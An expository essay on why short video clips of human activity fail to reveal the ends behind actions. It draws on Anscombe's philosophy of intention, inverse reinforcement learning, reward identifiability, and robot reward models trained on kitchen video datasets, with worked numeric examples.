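# Telling Means from Ends in Short Video Clips of Human Activity

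## Means, ends and what a short clip records

People do most things for the sake of something else. They chop vegetables in order to cook, and they cook in order to eat or to feed somebody. A *means* is something a person brings about because it helps to bring about something else, and an *end* is something a person wants for itself. Artificial intelligence researchers tend to call these *instrumental goals* and *terminal goals*. The distinction is ancient, but it now matters in practice because researchers train machines on video of everyday activity, some to build robots that can do housework and others to work out what people care about. Both groups often use *clips*, trimmed stretches of recorded activity that usually last a few seconds. A clip that short generally shows what someone did but not what it was for.

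### Asking "why?" about an onion

A six-second clip from a camera on a cook's forehead shows two hands steadying an onion on a board and a knife cutting through it. The cook wants chopped onion to make soup, and is making soup because a friend is coming to dinner. The chopped onion, the soup and the dinner are all reasons for the cutting, but only the chopped onion is visible in the clip.

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) used this kind of question as her test of intentional action. On her account, people act intentionally when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to what they are doing. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) separates that sense from two others. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants a cause, and someone who asks why you think there are chips for lunch wants evidence. Someone who asks "Why?" in Anscombe's sense wants the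 person's own reason for acting.

Anscombe's example is a man at a pump. By moving his arm up and down he works the pump, and by working the pump he refills a house's water supply. The water is poisoned, so by refilling the supply he poisons the people who live there. Anscombe holds that this is one action under a series of descriptions, and that the series has an order. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last, poisoning the people, answers "Why?" when asked about any of the earlier ones.

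Some true descriptions of a movement don't belong in its series. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. If he is telling the truth, he doesn't intend the poisoning, although his arm moves exactly as it would if he did. Similarly, when a cook's chopping wakes the baby, a camera can't record whether the cook wanted that or only foresaw it. Asking people why they act doesn't settle every case either, since, as Speaks objects, people who deceive themselves can be wrong about their reasons.

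The series of questions can also extend beyond the recording. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one can often continue it into the future. "I'm making soup" is a wider description of what the cook is doing now, and a longer recording of the same kitchen would probably confirm it. Dinner with the friend is hours away, so even the longer recording may not include it.

Anscombe holds that we can keep asking "What for?" until the person says what is desirable about the thing wanted, after which the question has no further use. "It's good to have friends round" might be enough. She rejects the Aristotelian proof that a person's actions must have a final end, and she adds that there are many kinds of good, so reaching such an answer compels nobody to want the thing. Some actions have no series of ends at all, and "for no particular reason" is sometimes a sensible reply.

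### Reward and value in the same kitchen

Machine learning expresses the distinction in numbers. The *reward* of a state measures how good that state is in itself. Its *value* is the total reward expected from that state onward, including its own. A useful means can therefore have a high value and a low reward.

Suppose the cook is a host who dislikes chopping onions (reward −1), is indifferent to the soup itself (0), and cares about feeding a friend (10). The friend has a cold and will come with probability 0.9. Soup in the pot then has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If chopped onion always leads to soup, its value is −1 + 9 = 8. Now suppose the cook is instead a hobbyist who enjoys knife work and wants nothing else from the evening.

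| State | Host's reward | Host's value | Hobbyist's reward | Hobbyist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion chopped | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Soup in the pot | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend fed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A chopped onion has a value of 8 for both cooks, and both pick up the knife. They behave differently only when something changes further along the chain. If the friend rings to cancel, the value of chopped onion drops to −1 for the host, who puts the knife down, while the hobbyist carries on. A six-second clip of chopping doesn't include the phone call, so it doesn't show this difference.

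Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the same two quantities for a process that never ends. The sum of rewards in such a process could grow without limit, so they subtract the best achievable long-run average reward from the reward at each step before summing. A single dinner ends, so its rewards can be summed without this subtraction.

### What a reward learner does

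A *reward learner* is a system that estimates a reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to every state) from human behaviour, choices or video. Marklund and colleagues introduce the difficulty with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she prefers the taste, it will cook more vegetables, when Alice would have liked a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues call the error of mixing value into the learned reward *conflation*.

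One well-established way to build a reward learner is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it sensible. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what goes wrong when the learner has a mistaken model of the person, set out the ingredients: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The learner then proposes a reward R, works out how someone with that reward would act, usually with some allowance for slips, and checks how probable that makes the actions it observed. In the Bayesian version,

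P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × …

where π_R(a | s) is the probability that a person with reward R takes action a in state s, and P(R) is how plausible the reward seemed beforehand. Put the two cooks through this calculation. Both rewards make chopping the thing to do, so if the allowance for slips is the same, six seconds of chopping favour neither, and the verdict falls to P(R), which is to say to whatever the designer assumed at the start.

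Steinhardt and Evans point out that the method was designed for more complete data than video. A car can log the position of its steering wheel, and a simulator can supply the effects of turning it. Video of a kitchen shows only part of the world and comes with no separate record of the actions, so the learner has to infer the actions before it can infer the reward.

Steinhardt and Evans's warning about long plans bears more directly on means and ends. Someone might spend 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that predicts actions by assuming this person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time. A system that models the plan can do better, but only if its model is nearly perfect, since a few small errors will bring it below 99 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans accept that how someone works may reveal the goal, and that a learner could benefit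 from using such detail. This is reasonable to hope for with 99 days of observation, but less so with a six-second clip.

### Who cuts the clips

How much of a plan survives in a clip depends on where someone cut it, and three widely different procedures are in use.

For the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset, described in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), Damen, Doughty and colleagues asked 32 people to wear a head-mounted camera every time they entered their own kitchens for three days, and to stop recording only when they left the room. The participants then watched their videos and spoke a commentary over them. For each phrase of commentary, four crowd workers marked where the action began and ended. This produced 39,564 segments with a mean length of 3.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.6 seconds. With a standard deviation that large, a minority of long segments must be pulling the average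 up.

So the cooks chose which actions to name, and other people marked where each one started and stopped. The cooks named "open" more often than "close", and Damen and colleagues suggest that the narrator was already attending to the next goal while closing a cupboard. Damen and colleagues also write that narration by the participants reflects "true intention", but it does so at only one level. The instructions were to use pairs of verb and object, and a sample transcript runs "take onion", "cut onion", "peel onion", "put peel in bin", which is the bottom of Anscombe's series. For higher levels, each participant gave only one sentence per recording on its overall goal or activity. With 432 recordings, that is about one such sentence for every 92 segments.

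The clips in Something-Something were staged for the dataset. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gave crowd workers captions with gaps, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and had them choose the objects and film themselves performing the action. The 108,499 videos last between 2 and 6 seconds, with an average of 4.03 seconds. The caption came before the action, and the worker decided when to start and stop the camera. A worker who picks up a shoe in one of these clips does so because the caption called for it. The worker may have none of the goals that usually lead people to pick up a shoe, so a reward learner that inferred such a goal from the clip could be wrong about the worker.

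*Ego4D* lies at the other extreme. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) collected 3,670 hours of video from 931 camera wearers, and a typical raw recording lasts eight minutes. Hired annotators, who had not been present, watched up to five minutes at a time, wrote a summary of one to three sentences, and then wrote a sentence about each thing the wearer did, each with a single timestamp. A timestamp marks only a moment, so anyone who wants clips must choose where they start and end. For the benchmark on hands and objects, Grauman and colleagues report 88,585 clips averaging 8.0 seconds. *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* (2023), a later study of action recognition, starts each clip at one narration and ends it at the next, so a clip's length depends on how soon the next narration follows. Grauman and colleagues counted 63.6 sentences a minute for someone harvesting crops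 and 0.17 for someone watching television, which would give clips of about a second for harvesting and several minutes for television.

Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has. Ego4D's annotators are in the detective's position. Their sentences can match the video perfectly and still leave open what the person intended to do.

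### An end in the dataset, a means in a life

Even the fullest of these records stops at a goal that serves some further one. A summary in Ego4D might read "the person does laundry in the washing machine", and few people do laundry for its own sake. *Ego4D Goal-Step* later labelled the same footage with goals, steps and substeps, but the top level is still the activity. A cooking dataset treats "make soup" as the end, even though the host makes soup as a means to something else. "The end" in a given model can therefore only mean the last goal in the chain that the model represents.

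The host's numbers show the problem with this. If we remove the friend from the model, the chain stops at the soup. We must still explain why anyone chops onions, and the obvious fix is to give the soup a reward of 9, which was its value in the longer chain. This fix does no harm when predicting what happens in the kitchen, and every model of human activity needs one like it at some point, because no dataset follows anyone all the way to what is good about having friends. But the reward becomes wrong when the missing part of the chain changes. If the friend cancels, the soup is worth nothing to the host, yet its reward in the model is still 9.

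### Teaching a task and finding out what people want

Whether this matters depends on what the clips are for. Grauman and colleagues mention one use in connection with their work on objects and how people change them. They note that there are many ways to cut a piece of lumber in half, and that a machine that recognises the same result in all of them could help robots learn from human demonstrations. In this use, a person names the task. If the person says "chop the onion", the robot needs to know what a chopped onion looks like and how hands produce one, but it can leave the reason to the person. For that one task, treating the chopped onion as the end is close to correct. Because the clip doesn't show that the onion is for soup, the robot can't tell whether to dice it coarsely or finely, or whether frozen onion would do. The person can still correct the robot or stop requesting the task.

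Finding out what people want is different, because the learner has to discover the end rather than being given it. If it mistakes the means for the end, it has failed at its only task. The host would be glad of soup from a shop, but the hobbyist would miss the cooking. Advice or help based on the wrong reading fails one of them, specifically where it departs from what they already do, which is where help is most useful.

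This second task also needs data that clips supply badly. Steinhardt and Evans borrow a distinction from econometrics between records that follow the same people over time and snapshots of different people at different moments. Two people who do different things may have different plans or may be at different stages of the same plan, and it is hard to tell which from snapshots alone. EPIC-KITCHENS followed each cook for three days, which provides a modest record over time, but a learner that receives its 3.7-second segments in shuffled order gets only snapshots.

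The same robot can combine both uses. It may learn to chop from clips and do so when asked, without causing confusion. If its makers then let it use the same learned reward to choose its own tasks, they are relying on that reward to represent what the household wants, even though nobody has told the robot about the friend.

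## Checking what a clip leaves undetermined

Before training on a clip, a designer can work out by hand how far it narrows down the purpose of the action, by applying Bayes' rule to a short list of candidate purposes. For many clips, watching leaves the purpose exactly as uncertain as it was before.

### Onion, then oil

Suppose the cook in the six-second clip of chopping is making soup, making a salad or preparing onions for the freezer. Before watching, we assign these purposes invented prior probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing what the clip shows if the cook had that purpose, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. All three purposes require a chopped onion, so we give chopping the same likelihood under each, and the probabilities remain 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 after watching.

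Now suppose oil is heating in a pan at the edge of the frame. Someone making soup would probably be heating oil by this point, but someone making a salad or filling the freezer probably wouldn't.

| Purpose | Prior | After the chopping | Likelihood of hot oil | Prior × likelihood | After the oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.90 |
| Salad | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
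| Freezing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

All the evidence comes from the pan, and a designer who crops the video to the hands throws it away.

It helps to repeat the calculation with different priors. Someone who starts with probabilities of 0.20 for soup, 0.50 for salad and 0.30 for freezing still puts soup at 0.20 after the chopping, but at 0.74 after the oil. If the answer matches the prior each time, as it does for the chopping, the clip adds no information about the goal.

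The method has two weaknesses. First, a purpose missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no clip can raise it, so a careful list includes "something else", even though its likelihoods are hard to guess. Second, the oil settles only one level of the series of reasons. A host expecting a friend heats oil in the same way as someone making soup for the week, so the clip doesn't change the relative probabilities of those two purposes.

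### Five clips of chopping

Repetition seems like it should help. Suppose we add the hypothesis that the person values chopped onion for itself, as the hobbyist does, and give it a prior of 0.1. Suppose also that a random moment in this person's kitchen is twice as likely to show chopping under this hypothesis as under the others. Each clip of chopping then doubles the odds, so five clips, treated as independent, raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 0.78.

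This would be right if we had picked five moments at random and found chopping in all of them. But suppose someone searched a video collection for "cut onion" and kept the first five results. Those clips would show chopping whatever the people in them valued, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1 however many clips we watch.

A ratio of exactly 1 holds only if the search didn't favor any purpose. If knife enthusiasts upload more footage than other cooks, the person in a given clip is more likely to be an enthusiast, but the same isn't true of cooks in general. The clips may also not be independent. Once a cook has started on a bag of onions, four more clips of chopping from the same evening are nearly certain under every hypothesis. The five clips then provide little more evidence than one clip, which would raise a probability of 0.1 only to 0.18.

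This problem is worse in some datasets than in others. In Something-Something, the number of clips of an action reflects how often the researchers asked for it. The full EPIC-KITCHENS recordings show how much of their kitchen time participants spent chopping, but a researcher who keeps only the segments labelled "cut" loses that information. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews work on how people choose routes and activities. It lists selection, people's beliefs and the constraints on them among the things that a learned reward can absorb when the model leaves out part of the situation.

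### Many people for a moment, one person for a hundred days

Even a fair sample of clips is a set of snapshots of different people (*repeated cross-sections*, in econometrics) rather than a long record of the same people (*panel data*). Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with an election campaign in which a candidate gives a speech and then gains two points in the polls. 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. If each poll asks different people, we can't tell which happened, because the totals are the same. Similarly, clips from a thousand kitchens might show many people chopping at six o'clock and many frying at half past six, without showing whether the people who chopped went on to fry.

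Long records of one person are better, but they tend to leave out events that would help show the person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an online service might log a student's reading of course notes for months but hold little about the exam or the internship that followed. A camera worn only in the kitchen misses what happens at a table in the next room.

In the example of the 99 dull days before a goal on day 100, the model in which the person enjoys dull tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A rival model that includes the plan but puts the goal one day early is wrong on days 99 and 100, so it scores 98 per cent, and a learner that selects only for accuracy will discard it. A learner that sees only five days drawn at random will probably never see the enjoyment model fail, because the sample will miss day 100 with a probability of about 0.95. Steinhardt and Evans note that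 a system with the enjoyment model will go wrong later if a short cut to the goal appears, because it will still expect the person to carry on with the dull tasks.

The onion example supports their own objection that the manner of working may reveal the goal. Chopping is equally likely under all three purposes, but cutting thin rings may not be. If the probability of seeing rings is 0.6 for a salad and 0.1 for either soup or freezing (invented figures again), seeing them raises the probability of a salad from 0.30 to 0.72. Reducing the clip to the label "cut onion" discards that evidence.

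Steinhardt and Evans answer with an example from the history of language modelling. The models that were best at predicting the next word at the time treated language more or less as a chain, in which each word depends on the words just before it, even though linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure. Modelling the trees helped only with sentences that have long or nested dependencies, which were too rare to affect the score much. Steinhardt and Evans suspect that modelling plans may also do little to improve the score, since knowing someone's purpose improves only a few predictions. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the reward, though someone then has to know which predictions those are.

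This is an analogy, and today's large language models handle long dependencies well without built-in trees. Their success suggests that a learner might pick up plans without being designed around them. But those models train on passages long enough to contain the dependencies, while a six-second clip shows the chopping and nothing that depends on it.

### What unlimited data would still leave open

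In a note introducing Steinhardt and Evans's essay, Rohin Shah observes that short-term data would stop being a problem if one had a person's entire *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation. A complete policy would include what the host does when the friend rings to cancel, so it would distinguish the host from the hobbyist, but it still wouldn't determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data, for several kinds of data including demonstrations.

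The best-known source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, pay that amount when the person enters the state, and take it back when the person leaves. For a task that ends, such as a dinner, the new reward for a step from s to s′ is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and Φ is zero at the beginning and the end. (If later rewards count for less, a discount factor multiplies Φ(s′).) In the host's kitchen, let Φ be 9 for a chopped onion and 0 for everything else. Serving the soup earns the 9 that the host expects from feeding the friend.

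| Step | Host's reward | Shifted reward | Hobbyist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the onion | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Stop after chopping | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Make soup from the chopped onion | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Serve the soup | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total: chop, then stop** | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| **Total: chop, cook and serve** | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Like the hobbyist's reward, the shifted reward gives 8 for chopping, but it subtracts 9 at the next step, whatever that step is. Every complete plan therefore has the same total as under the host's own reward. If the friend cancels, serving is worth nothing, so chopping leads to a total of −1 under both rewards, and someone following either one puts the knife down. No recording of the host's behaviour in this kitchen, however long, could therefore be evidence for one reward over the other.

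A short clip makes this worse because it ends before the 9 is subtracted. Fitting only the chopping step doesn't require a learner to include the subtraction, and without it the shifted reward is close to the hobbyist's.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out the general result, which goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, following a particular formula that allows for noise, and that the learner already knows what each action leads to and how heavily people discount the future. Under these assumptions, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential, "regardless of how rich the data is". Kang explains that we can infer from behaviour which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of their appeal comes from immediate reward and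 how much from what follows. Telling an end from a means requires this division between reward and value.

The table shows why. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on differences between actions, so adding the same amount to every action available in a state has no effect. Once the onion is chopped, stopping and cooking both lose 9, so the choice between them stays the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the result from the other direction: for any values assigned to the states before the end, exactly one reward function combines with those values to reproduce the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can be anything in situations that the person's behaviour never reaches.

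Researchers get around this by adding an assumption. Econometricians usually assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. In Kang's example, a study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine is specified in the model, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the data. In the kitchen, we could set the reward for stopping to 0 in every state. This rules out the shifted reward, which gives −9 for stopping after the onion is chopped. But it also gives the wrong rewards for a cook who hates waste, because stopping with a chopped onion has a negative reward for that cook. The method also requires knowing how often people stop, which we can't learn from a collection of clips of people chopping.

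Another option is to prefer rewards with few non-zero entries, which is one of the priors that *Efficient Reward Identification* uses. This also favors the host's reward, which has two such entries, over the shifted reward, which has four. But if nobody in the model ever does anything with soup except serve it, we can move the 9 from serving the soup to making it and still have two non-zero entries, so we can't tell from sparsity alone whether the cook wants the soup or the company.

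The ambiguity does little harm as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment it was learned from. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, in which researchers learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Because each recorded trip included the destination, the learner had to work out only how people trade traffic against hills and scenery on the way, which is much easier than working out why they made the trip.

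Equivalent reward functions can recommend different behaviour when the world changes. Suppose a housemate starts leaving chopped onion in the fridge. Opening the fridge never used to help with dinner, and it had a reward of 0 under both functions. The host can now open the fridge, make soup and serve it for a total reward of 9, which beats chopping by hand. A learner that has attached the shifted rewards to actions gets 0 − 9 + 9 = 0 for the same plan and 8 for the old one, so it recommends chopping by hand to somebody who dislikes it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that none of the standard models can guarantee that a learned reward will recommend the right behaviour once actions have different consequences.

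### A wrong model of the cook

So far the learner has had the right model of how people's wants lead to their actions, but real learners don't have one. Some assume that people always take the best action. Others assume *Boltzmann rationality*, where the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people make mistakes but rarely serious ones. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong such a model can be before the learner infers the wrong reward, again with unlimited data.

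The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, but Boltzmann rationality is considerably more robust. If we only need a reward with the right best behaviour, it is enough that people take the best action most often and each of the others sometimes. If we need the reward to rank all possible behaviours correctly, we can be wrong only about how noisy people are. Neither model tolerates a mistake about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. A mistake about discounting is acceptable if we know that the true reward falls on a single step, but then we would already know that the person has only one end.

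These results count any difference as a failure, and Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to a reward that is only slightly wrong. But in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure how far apart two rewards are and conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward. One theorem in the paper shows that, in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some pairs of rewards are almost as different as two rewards can be but produce almost identical behaviour.

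Such a pair is easy to build. Both rewards contain the same large potential, which has no effect on behaviour. One adds a tiny preference for soup over salad, and the other adds a tiny preference for salad over soup. Two people with these rewards behave almost identically but want opposite things. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real kitchens come close to it. A host who cares a great deal about seeing a friend is probably far from it.

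Steinhardt and Evans give a more ordinary example, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They ran two learners on the same data about her choices. One assumed that she acts optimally apart from random slips, and after six days of waiting it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. The other allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate costs, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident of this.

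The learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. The learner can also make the opposite mistake, because people often know things that the observer doesn't. Rawat and Rust explain that econometric models allow for this by treating the observer's view as partial, which is why a definite rule can look random from outside. If a host chops onions whenever a friend is coming, but the camera doesn't record the messages on the host's phone, the host will seem to be in the mood for chopping on some evenings and not on others.

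A learner that only looks for the simplest combination of a reward and a model of the person can't learn both from the same recordings, according to a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, including some in which an effective treatment was available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it at all. They argue that standard methods couldn't determine which is true even with unlimited data on what he would do in other circumstances, and that people determine it by drawing on what they know about addiction.

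### Finding out which limit applies

A designer can test two accounts of what a person wants by looking for a situation in which they predict different actions. If there is one, such as the phone call that separates the host from the hobbyist, then the clip was too short or the camera pointed the wrong way, and a better recording could help. If no such situation exists, as with the host's reward and the shifted one, more footage of the same kitchen won't help, and the designer needs an assumption or some evidence besides behaviour, such as what the cook says. Rerunning the inference with a different discount rate, amount of noise and guess about what the person knew is also useful. If the preferred account changes, the result depends on the assumed model of the person and isn't settled by the clip.

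When none of this produces an answer, the learner doesn't have to guess. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in a changed environment, given what it has done so far. In the chopping clip, the cook might stop if the friend cancels or might carry on, so a machine that has seen only the clip should ask before it chops another onion.

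## How training on clips turns a step into the goal

Most systems that learn from clips can't ask the person what the goal was. Their training still needs a goal to measure progress against, so they have to get it from the clip. In one six-second clip labelled "open drawer", a hand reaches for a kitchen drawer and pulls it fully open. In the six seconds after the clip ends, the person takes out a corkscrew and shuts the drawer. The main methods of getting a reward from human video derive the goal in different ways, but none of them can identify the corkscrew as the goal from this clip.

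### Captions

One place to look is the caption. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier called DVD (Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator) to judge whether two videos show the same task. Each training example has three videos. Two of them, d and d′, share an activity label, and the third, e, has a different one. If R(a, b) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a and b show the same task, training raises the average of

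log R(d, d′) + log(1 − R(d, e))

The human videos come from the second version of Something-Something, which sorts 220,837 videos into 174 classes. Two videos count as the "same task" if they belong to the same class, such as "Closing something". One person may shut a drawer to keep the cat out and another to get past the drawer, but the correct answer for that pair is still "same task". The classifier therefore learns to ignore any sign of why the person acted.

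To use DVD, somebody films a person doing the task. The robot's planner then predicts a video of what would follow from each of many action sequences, and the robot carries out the sequence whose video gets the highest R when paired with the person's. Chen and colleagues trained one version on human videos of six tasks plus 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks. With it, a real robot closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left in 14 of 20, although the robot demonstrations included no pushing to the left. With versions trained without human video, it succeeded at most 5 times with the door and 8 with the box. With random movement, it succeeded 5 times at each task.

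### Frame order

A *progress score* measures how close a frame is to the end of the clip, which is treated as the goal. In the simplest kind, researchers label the first frame 0, the last frame 1, and the frames between in proportion to time, then train a network to predict a frame's label from its image.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, keep only the order of the frames. They assume that the people in the recordings act optimally and that optimal behaviour always advances towards the goal, so that the later of two frames is always the closer one. A network u gives every frame a number. Training repeatedly picks a recording and two of its frames, sᵢ and sⱼ, and adjusts u to maximise the average of

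1[i > j] · log( exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)) ) + 1[i < j] · log( exp u(sⱼ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)) )

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each fraction is the network's probability for the correct order, so training pushes the numbers up along the recording, and the last frame ends up with the highest.

To turn the ranking into a reward, Yang and colleagues set u to 0 at the start and compute p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))), the probability that frame s is further along than the first one. The robot receives log p(s) at every step. If u is 0 for the shut drawer, 1 for the half-open drawer and 3 for the open one, the rewards are −0.69, −0.31 and −0.05 per step. Yang and colleagues remark that p behaves like a value function, so using it as a reward at each step is what Marklund and colleagues call conflation.

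The full method adds a second term, α(log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))), where α is a weight and D is a classifier that distinguishes frames of the demonstrations from frames of the robot's own attempts. This term is meant to keep the robot out of situations where the ranking is uninformative. It also discourages the robot from continuing past the end of the demonstration, since none of the "open drawer" clips show a corkscrew in the hand.

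The following example uses invented but typical numbers to show how a plain progress score treats the drawer. It assumes that the network fits its labels perfectly and bases its score on the positions of the drawer and the hand.

| Time | What the frame shows | Label in the six-second clip | Score after training on that clip | Label if the clip had run for 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drawer shut | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
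| 2 s | Hand on the handle | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 s | Drawer half open | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6 s | Drawer fully open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 s | Hand lifting out the corkscrew | none | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 s | Drawer half shut | none | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 12 s | Drawer shut, corkscrew on the counter | none | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The score doesn't change when the person picks up the corkscrew, and the score is back at 0 by the time the corkscrew is on the counter. If the reward is the change in score, the negative reward in the second half of the episode exactly cancels the positive reward from the first half.

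Not every progress score would do this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models for robots, points out that developers often check a score by testing whether it is higher for later frames of successful demonstrations, and that any number that goes up with time passes this check. A network that had learned to track elapsed time might leave the score at 1 while the person shuts the drawer. That would look more sensible here, but the network would also leave the score at 1 if the drawer slid shut by accident.

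### Nearness to an image

A third approach specifies the goal with a picture. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built VIP, a network φ that turns each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers (an *embedding*) so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how long it takes to get from one frame to the other. For a goal frame g, write d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ for the distance of frame o from the goal. Training minimises

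L(φ) = E over g of { (1 − γ) · E[d(o₁)] + log E[exp(c(o) + γ·d(o′) − d(o))] }

where E stands for an average, o₁ is the first frame of the stretch of video, o and o′ are neighbouring frames, γ is a discount factor of 0.98, and c(o) is 1 unless o is the goal itself, when it is 0. (These signs follow the paper's derivation and its pseudo-code. The final formula as printed has the signs of the last two distances reversed.)

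The first term pulls the beginning of the stretch towards the goal. The second grows quickly if a frame is closer to the goal than 1 + γ·d(o′), that is, if it is less than about one step further away than the frame after it. In the ideal case, the frame just before the goal has a distance of 1, the one before that 1.98, and the one before that 2.94. These distances come from a simple reward of −1 for every frame that isn't the goal and 0 for the goal.

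Each VIP training step picks a random stretch within a clip and uses the last frame of that stretch as the goal, though later accounts often describe the goal as the last frame of each video. Any frame in the clip except the first can be the goal, so the half-open drawer is the goal in some training steps and the fully open drawer in others. The goal never comes from after the clip ends. The training data were about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, each 10 to 150 frames long.

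When a robot uses VIP, a person supplies a goal image, and each step is rewarded by how much it reduces the distance to that image. Over a whole plan, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so reaching an intermediate state adds nothing to the total by itself.

Ma and colleagues expect the distances to be reliable because people in videos are close to optimal at reaching their goals. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning from Egocentric Human Video*, object that people hesitate, get interrupted and do two things at once. If someone with a hand on the drawer stops for three seconds to answer a question, every frame before the pause is counted as three seconds further from the open drawer than it should be.

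### Models that take an instruction

The reward models of 2025 and 2026 aim to cover many tasks with one network, and most take the goal as a sentence. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) took a four-billion-parameter model that already handled pictures and text and trained it on more than a million recordings. Most show robots, but some are human videos from collections such as EPIC-KITCHENS. In a successful recording of T frames, the progress label of frame t is t/T. A separate success label is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all others. Robometer also learns from pairs of recordings which one does the task better, so it can use failed attempts without progress labels.

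Operators sometimes keep recording after finishing a task, so the team checked ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended. This corrects for recordings that run too long, but it can't correct the drawer clip, whose labeled task, opening the drawer, does end at the last frame.

Two of Robometer's training techniques give odd results in the drawer example. The first, *video rewind*, creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful recording backwards and giving those frames falling labels. An "open drawer" clip played backwards looks much like a person shutting a drawer, so the technique teaches the model to lower the score when the person with the corkscrew shuts the drawer. Lowering the score is correct when a robot has been told to open the drawer.

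The second technique pairs a recording with the instruction from a different one and sets all its progress labels to 0, so that good work on the wrong task counts as no progress. If the "open drawer" clip is paired with the instruction "take corkscrew", the labels imply that opening the drawer does not help someone take the corkscrew. That exact pairing must be rare in a million recordings. But finely cut clips give almost every step of an activity its own instruction, so a clip of one step can be paired with the instruction for another step of the same plan and labeled as no progress.

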